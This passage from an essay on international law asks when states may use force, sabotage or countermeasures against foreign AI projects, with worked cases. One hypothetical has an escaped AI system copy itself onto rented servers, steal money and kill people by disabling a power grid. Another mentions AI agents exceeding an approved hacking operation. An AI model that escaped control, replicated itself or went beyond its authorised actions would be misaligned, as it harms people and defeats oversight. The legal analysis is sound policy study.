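The membership might be more useful in the Security Council, where the United States and China hold two of the five vetoes. If they agreed that a foreign project threatened the peace and won seven more votes, the Council could authorize force against a member or an outsider, unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed it. The draft asks members to try an appeal to the Council and other steps first, but it does not require them to stop if the appeal fails.

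The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not show that states may act without the Council. The Council itself imposed the sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program, and those on North Korea in 2006, after it left the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but neither has officially defended its legality. The draft's other examples, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025, were legally disputed at the time.

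More recent attacks on data centers don't set a precedent for striking first either. On March 1, 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, but the war between Iran, Israel and the United States had begun the day before. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centers. During a war, a data center can be a lawful target if it effectively contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Meeting that test does not give a state the right to start a war.

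### Three worked cases

Suppose Orland fears three AI projects. Vesta's army is secretly building a system that could help it win a war. A firm in Tarsia is training a commercial system with its government's permission. A third system has escaped from its developer and is running on servers in five countries.

| Element | Vesta's secret project | The firm's training run | The escaped system |
|---|---|---|---|
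| What is the armed attack? | A later assault that uses the system | None; the danger is an accident | Cyberattacks that kill people, if they occur |
| Who is the author? | Vesta | Nobody | Depends on who released it |
| Is it imminent? | Only with evidence of a planned assault | No | Yes, once deadly attacks are under way |
| Do other means remain? | Usually: talks, inspections, better defenses | Yes: Tarsia's regulators, chip suppliers | Yes: the host countries can switch off servers |
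| What force would suffice? | A strike on the site, though it may only cause delay | Disabling the site before training ends | Probably none, unless it reached every copy |

### Vesta's secret project

Orland's spies learn that in eight months Vesta will let thousands of AI agents design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it would clearly warrant disruption. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond.

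The responsible state is easy to identify, because an army's acts are its state's acts. The attack is harder to identify, because developing software in a data center is not itself an attack. Orland has to point to an attack Vesta will carry out with the system, such as disabling Orland's air defenses with a cyberattack and then firing missiles. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if it does as much damage as bombs would.

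Suppose Orland estimates a 60 percent chance that the project succeeds, a 50 percent chance that success would let Vesta disarm Orland, and a 30 percent chance that Vesta would then attack. Multiplying these gives a 9 percent chance of an attack. If Orland intercepts a firm order to attack as soon as the system is ready, the chance that Vesta would use its advantage to attack might rise to 90 percent, and the overall chance of an attack to 27 percent. Even with proof of hostile intent, an attack would be unlikely because the technology might fail. International law sets no minimum probability, but it would be hard to call this attack identified, much less imminent. Orland's case for self-defense would be much stronger if later tests showed that the system worked.

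Orland also has to show that only force would protect it. It could publish its evidence, demand inspections or offer to limit its own AI in return. Vesta might try to reassure Orland. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how a leading country could do this, for example by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, since a country that became overwhelmingly strong would lose little by breaking them and could later elect or appoint more aggressive leaders. But if Orland is unsure whether Vesta's system would bring dominance, a modest promise might prevent a war. Orland could also make its own infrastructure harder to disable, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend for the American AI industry.

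If force became necessary, a strike on the data center's power supply would be easier to defend than one on Vesta's national grid. A nuclear explosion high above Vesta would be grossly disproportionate because it would wreck electronics across the country. But a narrow strike might not achieve much. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and notes that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. If each strike delayed the work by only three months, Orland would be starting an open-ended bombing campaign unless it had a plan for using that time.

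### The firm's permitted training run

The firm in Tarsia plans to use 3 × 10^25 computing operations, thirty times the draft treaty's limit, to build an assistant for office work. Tarsia has not joined the treaty and has approved the plan. Orland's scientists think there is a 5 percent chance that the firm will lose control of the system, with disastrous results worldwide.

Permitting the run does not make it Tarsia's own act, but rival governments may see it as one. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as part of American state power. Such suspicions are understandable when governments buy AI from the same companies, but they do not establish the direction or control that the law requires. If Tarsia's army ordered the system and planned to attack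 with it, the case would resemble Vesta's.

Nobody in Tarsia currently intends to attack anyone. The unwilling or unable test does not help Orland either, because it applies when a state fails to stop a private group that is attacking or about to attack. Orland's dispute with Tarsia is about how dangerous a business is.

Orland has options other than bombing. It could share its evidence with Tarsia's regulators and offer to pay for safety tests. Orland and its allies might also be able to cut off the supply of chips, since a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Bombing would have to happen before training ends, because the firm could copy the finished system elsewhere within hours. The data center might also serve hospitals and banks, and UNIDIR warns that attacks on shared data centers can spread disruption through civilian life.

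### Can an accident be an armed attack?

The words "armed attack" suggest a deliberate act, and states usually treat accidents differently. When a stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not claim a right to strike back. Other governments treated the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, as a safety failure. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice noted that nobody had proved that a mine was meant for the American-flagged tanker that hit it.

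An accident also differs from a mistake. The American crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 misidentified its target but meant to fire. If the firm loses control of its system, nobody will have decided to use force.

One could object that the firm and Tarsia know about the danger. Someone who knowingly takes a 5 percent risk of killing millions is much more blameworthy than someone who could not have foreseen a fault, and many criminal codes punish extreme recklessness almost as severely as intent. This is a good argument for holding Tarsia responsible, but international law already requires states to take reasonable care that dangerous activities, such as running reactors and chemical plants, do not seriously harm other countries. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, a summary of an essay by the lawyer Jon Truby from the Centre for International Law at NUS,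 applies this duty to superintelligence. If Tarsia neglects the duty, Orland can demand that Tarsia stop and respond with measures short of force, but neglect does not amount to an armed attack.

Self-defense might therefore permit force against a small missile attack but not to prevent an accident that could kill far more people, which is an uncomfortable result. The Security Council could still act, because a "threat to the peace" need not involve hostile intent. It called the 2014 Ebola outbreak such a threat, and it could do the same for a reckless training run and authorize force, unless a permanent member vetoed the decision.

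### A system that nobody controls

At first, the escaped system only copies itself onto rented servers in five countries and pays for them with money it has stolen. These are crimes for the police to deal with, not an armed attack. Then it shuts down part of Orland's power grid, and 200 people die.

If an army had done this, few would deny that it was an armed attack. Who committed it depends on how the system got loose. If Vesta's armed forces released the system against Orland, it is Vesta's weapon, and Vesta is responsible even if its forces can no longer recall the system. If criminals released it to hurt Orland, it is their weapon, and the dispute about attacks by private groups applies. If its developer lost control of it, there may be no human attacker.

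It is unclear whether the AI system itself could count as the attacker. That it is neither a state nor a legal person is the lesser obstacle, because Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, and governments that claim self-defense against armed groups do not ask whether the groups have legal personality. A more serious difficulty is that an armed group consists of people who choose to attack and can be put on trial. A forest fire or a virus can also cross a border and kill, but neither commits an attack. An AI agent falls somewhere between these and an armed group. It can select targets, hide and change its methods, so stopping it may feel much like fighting an armed group.

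No international court has decided this question. Extending the argument about armed groups to treat the system as an attacker would be defensible, since self-defense exists to stop violence rather than to punish anyone. But many states already reject the rule for armed groups. The extension also would not explain why the five countries whose territory Orland wants to bomb must accept the strikes, because none of them has attacked Orland.

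Those countries are probably in danger themselves and have good reason to cooperate, so Orland should ask them to switch off the servers. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of acting in time, the chance that all five succeed is about 59 percent, and one surviving copy could spread again. If one country refused, Orland might have an argument for disabling the servers there, but not for bombing the other four. It would also have to be sure that no copies existed elsewhere, or the strike would cause damage without ending the attack.

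Planning would improve these odds more than a wider right to use force would. Truby wants a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for dealing with such a system.

### The case for stretching the rule

The law is based on the assumption that a state can usually survive waiting until it is attacked. It can then fight back, call on allies and seek compensation. These remedies would be useless if Vesta could disarm Orland in a single attack, or if a superintelligent system escaped control and killed everyone. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power because of much smaller risks.

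A state may also lose the chance to act before there is an attack to identify. Mazarr, who opposes MAIM, notes that the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to prevent its rivals from striking. If so, a test that required clear signs of an attack would make Orland wait until it could no longer respond. The Security Council might be unable to help, because the United States and China lead in AI and each can veto action against itself.

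An American report of 1946 proposed widening the term "armed attack" for atomic bombs. Governments could do the same for an AI system that may be a more dangerous weapon.

A careful version of the new rule would be much narrower than MAIM. It could apply only if a country was close to completing a superintelligent system, had refused inspections, and would soon be impossible for other states to stop. States using force would have to publish their evidence, strike only the hardware, and accept an independent review. On this view, a small risk of an unjust strike is better than a real chance of losing everything.

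### The case against it

The proposed rule depends on facts that outsiders may be unable to check. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticizes MAIM on this ground. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a country could advance in steps too small to justify a response. A foreign government relying on spies will know even less, so it risks either bombing a harmless project or waiting for certainty until it is too late to act.

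Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that states have a reason to attack if they believe a rival's AI will bring decisive power, even if that belief is wrong. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world where countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, and as low under an internationally agreed halt. But if a country stayed outside the agreement, the draft treaty, which Scher also helped write, would bring back those threats through Article XII.

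The size of the possible disaster does not by itself determine whether force is justified. Suppose a strike would reduce the chance of human extinction by only one percentage point, because the target would rebuild and other projects would continue. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. If the strike also carried a 3 percent risk of a nuclear war that killed three billion people, it would kill 90 million on average. Nobody knows the true figures, and slightly different guesses would reverse the result. A rule that depends on such guesses would let a government justify almost any decision it had already made.

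Governments could easily abuse the rule too. Two ordinary published models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each used more than 10^24 operations in training, according to Scher and colleagues. Under the draft, a large training run would justify force only if it was also meant to produce superintelligence. But several American companies openly say they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks. Russia could quote their statements and claim a right to bomb data centers in Virginia. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war to falling hopelessly behind.

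The argument for extending the rule is most persuasive when a state is building a system for an attack it has already planned. Orland could then rely on the last-window test, which some lawyers already accept. The argument is much weaker in the case of the firm in Tarsia, because Orland would have to justify force when no one had attacked or intended to attack. If a serious risk of accident were enough to justify force, states could claim self-defense against each other's nuclear reactors and virus laboratories.

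## What may defenders do without using force?

A state can act against a foreign danger long before self-defense would let it use force. It can refuse to trade with the country responsible, sabotage a project with a cyberattack, or suspend a treaty obligation to pressure its government. Some of these acts need no legal justification, but if an act violates the target's rights, the state has to justify it as a countermeasure or plead necessity, which have different conditions.

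### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Orland may stop selling chips to Vesta, expel its diplomats, refuse visas to its scientists and cut off aid. Such acts, which lawyers call retorsion, are lawful because no general rule obliges a state to trade with another country or be friendly to it. Orland does not have to prove that an attack is imminent or that Vesta has broken the law, so it can act on weak evidence, years before any attack.

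The main limits on measures short of force come from treaties. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the 1985 American trade embargo on Nicaragua breached a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956, but not the customary ban on intervention. Many trade agreements have exceptions for national security, but governments cannot always decide for themselves whether an exception applies. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review Russia's use of such an exception against Ukraine, although it decided in Russia's favor.

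Most sanctions count as retorsion. Freezing the assets of a foreign central bank is more doubtful, because states normally owe one another's property immunity.

### When a cyber operation breaks the law

Breaking into computers in another country may violate three different rules.

- **Sovereignty.** Governments disagree about whether unauthorized access is unlawful in itself. France treats a cyberattack on its systems as a possible breach of sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that international law contains no such separate rule for cyber operations.
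- **Non-intervention.** A state may not coerce another over matters that each state is free to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy.
- **The ban on force.** A cyber operation can violate Article 2(4) if its scale and effects are like those of a conventional attack.

The Nicaragua judgment used scale and effects to identify an armed attack, but many governments now apply the same idea to the lower threshold of a use of force. Nuno Marques, who studies law and cybersecurity, lists Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among the governments that look mainly at whether an operation causes death, injury, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

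Suppose Orland hacks the data center where Vesta is training its military AI system.

| What Orland does | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Copies the project's files | Espionage, which international law does not generally ban; some lawyers see a breach of sovereignty |
| Corrupts the training data, so the system works badly | Probably not force; possibly unlawful intervention |
| Locks the servers for a month without damaging them | Disputed; many governments would see at least a breach of sovereignty |
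| Makes the chips overheat and burn out | Probably force |
| Shuts down the regional power grid, and hospital patients die | Force, and possibly an armed attack |

Orland might intend only to damage the chips but cause the power failure by mistake. Marques argues that a state should be held responsible for effects it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it intended them. This matters especially for AI-enabled cyber weapons, because even their designers may be unable to explain why the software behaved as it did.

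### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, is the best-known test of these rules. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, describes how it infected computers at the Natanz plant that had no network connection and changed the speed at which the centrifuges spun, while making the computers appear to be working normally. Its makers could not send it instructions inside the plant, so they had to build everything it would do into the code. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

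If a bomb had done the damage Stuxnet did, few lawyers would doubt that it was a use of force. Some of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual* thought Stuxnet was grave enough to be an armed attack. But the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state has publicly called it even a use of force.

The muted response to Stuxnet is poor evidence that it was lawful, since its makers never acknowledged it or offered a legal defense. Iran may also have preferred not to draw attention to its losses. If Stuxnet was a use of force, its makers needed the same right of self-defense as they would have needed to bomb Natanz. Using software made deaths less likely, which supports a claim of proportionality, but it did not make an Iranian attack any more imminent.

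Stuxnet also spread to computers outside Natanz. Marques considers this a foreseeable risk of such software, so a state that releases it cannot excuse the harm as an accident.

### Corrupting an AI project's data

Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by secretly corrupting the data that Chinese systems learn from. They conclude that China's research is very unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defense. In most cases the research does not violate any other American right either, which rules out countermeasures.

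The United States would therefore need an operation that breaks no rule. Corn and Jensen think this is possible. Corrupting data is unlikely to count as force, and it is unlawful intervention only if it is coercive. To judge coercion, they would ask whether the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China.

That test is hard to apply to secret sabotage. Chinese developers who think their model has turned out badly are not giving in to any demand. But the operation would be meant to stop China from carrying out its own technology policy, which seems to take away the kind of choice the rule protects. Governments that regard sovereignty as a separate rule would also find Corn and Jensen's conclusion difficult to accept, because the operation would interfere with computers on Chinese territory even if it coerced nobody.

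This argument covers only carefully limited operations. Several proposals to sabotage rival AI projects go much further, and destroying a data center's equipment would again raise the question of whether self-defense justifies it.

### Countermeasures

If Vesta breaks a legal obligation to Orland, Orland may respond by breaking one of its own obligations to Vesta, under conditions the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the articles or their commentaries by early 2010.

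Under the articles, a countermeasure is lawful only if:

1. The target state has already broken international law.
2. The aim is to make it comply or repair the harm, not to punish it.
3. The injured state has asked it to comply, given notice and offered to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
4. The measure is proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, allows normal legal relations to resume afterward.
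5. It does not involve force or violate fundamental human rights or any peremptory norm.

In 1978, for example, France stopped the airline Pan Am from using a smaller aircraft for the last part of its flights to Paris. The United States thought this broke an aviation agreement and ordered Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles. The order never took effect because the governments agreed to arbitration, but the tribunal held that the United States had been entitled to issue it.

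A state may not take countermeasures before a breach has occurred. If Orland suspends a treaty because it expects Vesta to break the law next year, Orland itself breaks the law. A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about the breach, even if it acts in good faith.

A state may breach international law long before an attack. A threat of force is unlawful in itself, and so is knowingly letting a private group prepare violence against a neighbor. If Tarsia tolerates a firm building drones to attack Orland, Orland can respond with countermeasures while the drones are still in the factory.

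A reckless AI project is harder to classify. Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and by then it would be too late to prevent the harm. But a state may have a separate duty to assess the risk beforehand. In 2015, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a government that allowed a dangerous training run without assessing the risk could be in breach before anything went wrong.

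Stuxnet would be difficult to defend as a countermeasure. There was a prior breach, because Iran had disobeyed the Security Council's 2006 order to stop enriching uranium. But Stuxnet's makers gave no notice. Britain and some other governments argue that a state need not always give notice before a cyber operation, since a warning could expose its methods. Even if notice was not required, Stuxnet physically damaged centrifuges, and it could not be a countermeasure if that made it a use of force.

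### Can other states join in?

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice wrote that only the victims of Nicaragua's unlawful acts could have taken proportionate countermeasures against it, and that the United States could not do so on their behalf. The International Law Commission later left open whether any state may respond when a state breaches an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression.

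State practice has moved toward allowing countermeasures by states that are not themselves victims of a breach, but governments remain divided. In 2019, Estonia said that such states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyberattack, while France rejected collective countermeasures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, though Russia had not attacked them. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure. But it followed an obvious and very serious breach, so it offers little support for states that act together against a breach they only expect.

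### A law for the period before war

Countermeasures require a breach of international law, so they are of little use against military preparations that no rule forbids. The law professor Asaf Lubin argued in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) that international law should regulate preparation itself. He took the term *jus ante bellum* ("law before war") from moral philosophers who ask how a country can prepare for war without making an unjust war more likely.

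Lubin divides preparation into four kinds: developing and trading weapons, placing forces or malicious software in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers. He finds that existing law covers each poorly. For example, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons can comply with the laws of war. The United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined it, and only a handful of its 174 parties say publicly that they conduct such reviews. International criminal law covers planning and preparing aggression, but the threshold for prosecution is very high.

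Lubin gives the example of an imaginary fleet of AI-guided drones called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it on battles in open countryside, and an army then sends it into a crowded city. The fleet mistakes people repairing rooftop antennas for fighters and sends its operators far more alerts than they can check, so they begin approving strikes without thinking. Today, the law would mostly respond after civilians had died. Under Lubin's approach, the bad design and the later deaths could count as one continuous violation that began in the laboratory.

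States could make this change by adopting a new treaty, or courts and governments could read existing rules more broadly. Lubin thinks broader readings will usually be more productive. For instance, a duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks might come to restrict hiding malicious software in another country's systems during peacetime.

Lubin is mainly concerned with preventing unlawful conduct in war, but his proposal would also give threatened states more ways to respond. If certain preparations were unlawful, a state injured by them could take countermeasures before any attack, though still without using force.

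It is hard to decide which preparations to forbid. Almost every army develops weapons and collects intelligence, and Lubin does not settle how to define the forbidden preparations or how anyone could monitor secret work. A vague rule would let rivals accuse each other constantly. A narrow ban on something inspectors can check, such as connecting an AI system to nuclear launch controls, would be more useful.

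### The plea of necessity

Unlike a countermeasure, the plea of necessity does not require the target to have done anything wrong, so it can apply to accidents and to attacks whose perpetrator is unknown. The plea is also separate from the requirement that force in self-defense be necessary, and the International Committee of the Red Cross warns against confusing it with military necessity in the law of armed conflict.

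Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission prepared, sets the conditions for pleading necessity. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea or if the state contributed to the danger. A successful plea does not cancel the obligation, which applies again once the danger has passed, and the state may have to pay for the damage it caused.

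In March 1967, the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off southwestern England, outside British territorial waters. Its cargo of more than 100,000 tons of crude oil began to pollute the coast. After salvage attempts failed and the ship broke apart, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain gave no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else, and no government protested.

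The International Law Commission cited the Torrey Canyon case as an example of necessity. It fits the conditions well, since the oil was already leaking, nobody was on board, and destroying a broken ship did little harm to Liberia. Britain bombed the ship, but the case is almost no guide to whether a state may bomb a working factory in another country.

### How distant can the peril be?

The International Court of Justice examined the plea of necessity in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, and said that a distant but certain peril can be imminent. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the dams, but Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared damage to nature and to Budapest's drinking water.

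The judges accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. Their remark about distant perils would help a state facing a slow but unavoidable disaster. It did not help Hungary, because the predicted damage was uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and Hungary had helped create the situation by signing the treaty and changing its mind about the schedule.

The Court also ruled against Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part of the project. Czechoslovakia had responded to Hungary's breach by diverting most of the Danube's flow on the shared stretch of river into its own canal. The judges held that the diversion was too harmful to be a lawful countermeasure.

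A 5 percent risk that an AI training run will end in disaster does not meet the standard of certain peril, however terrible the disaster would be. But the Commission's commentary accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Even under that standard, a government would need more than a disputed estimate by its own scientists.

The plea fits the escaped AI system much better. Suppose that after the deadly attack on its power grid, Orland finds a copy of the system on servers in Tarsia and deletes it remotely without permission. The peril is present, and deleting a program does Tarsia little harm. But the plea would fail if Tarsia's police could have switched off the servers in time, or if the operation also erased Tarsia's hospital records. It might also fail if Orland's carelessness had allowed the system to escape. Germany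 and the Netherlands accept that necessity can justify some responses to serious cyberattacks.

### Why necessity cannot excuse aggression

Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, no excuse can justify breaking a peremptory norm. The ban on aggression is such a norm, so a government with no right of self-defense cannot justify bombing another country by pleading necessity. Such an attack would usually also fail Article 25's test for necessity, because it would seriously damage the target's essential interests.

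Governments have occasionally tried to justify military action by pleading necessity. Belgium told the International Court of Justice in 1999 that necessity could justify NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia if the Court found it otherwise unlawful. The Court never ruled on that argument. Some lawyers have suggested that minor uses of force fall outside the peremptory norm, which would leave some room for necessity. However, if a state could plead necessity against a distant danger that did not meet the test for self-defense, the limits in Article 51 would mean very little.

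### Companies that want to strike back

Article 51 gives rights to states, so a company under attack has no right of self-defense under the Charter. It also cannot take countermeasures, which excuse only a state's breaches of its obligations. Domestic law mainly determines what the company may do.

A company can normally protect its own network. Lawfare gives monitoring and blocking malicious traffic as examples. Entering the attacker's computers, often called hacking back, is usually a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids unauthorized access. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a hospital security chief who watches thieves copy data from her network. If she enters the next computer along the route to interrupt the transfer, she commits a federal crime.

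The rule protects other victims, though it seems unfair to the hospital. Attackers often work through other victims' computers, so a company that strikes back could disable another hospital. A company also has no authority to start a confrontation with a foreign government.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given companies a legal defense for hacking back, but neither reached a floor vote. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee announced a broader proposal in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). It would let the president issue letters of marque for operations against foreign hackers. Governments once gave these licenses to private ships to attack enemy vessels.

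On August 12, President Trump took a more limited approach in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which orders a program letting approved American companies spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. Federal officials must approve each operation in writing and supervise it. Officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) concludes that the order does not appear to allow companies to hack back on their own.

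*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) explains that the program relies on an exemption in the 1986 law for authorized law enforcement and intelligence work. No court has directly decided whether that exemption covers private contractors. The order also does not protect companies from prosecution under the laws of the country whose computers they enter. On October 15, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still choosing the program's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

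The companies would be acting under American direction, so their operations would probably count as acts of the United States. The order requires officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, but that assumption does not bind other countries. If the group turned out to be part of Vesta's army, the United States would have launched a cyberattack on Vesta's armed forces, and Vesta could demand compensation or take countermeasures if the operation broke international law.

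Automatic responses make such mistakes more likely. According to the Australian Army paper, software that hacks back by itself would have to make complex legal and factual judgments to stay within the law, and a wrong judgment could escalate a conflict. Cooper and Chertoff warn that a company could face heavy liability if its AI agents went beyond an approved operation, because the agents would no longer be under government supervision.
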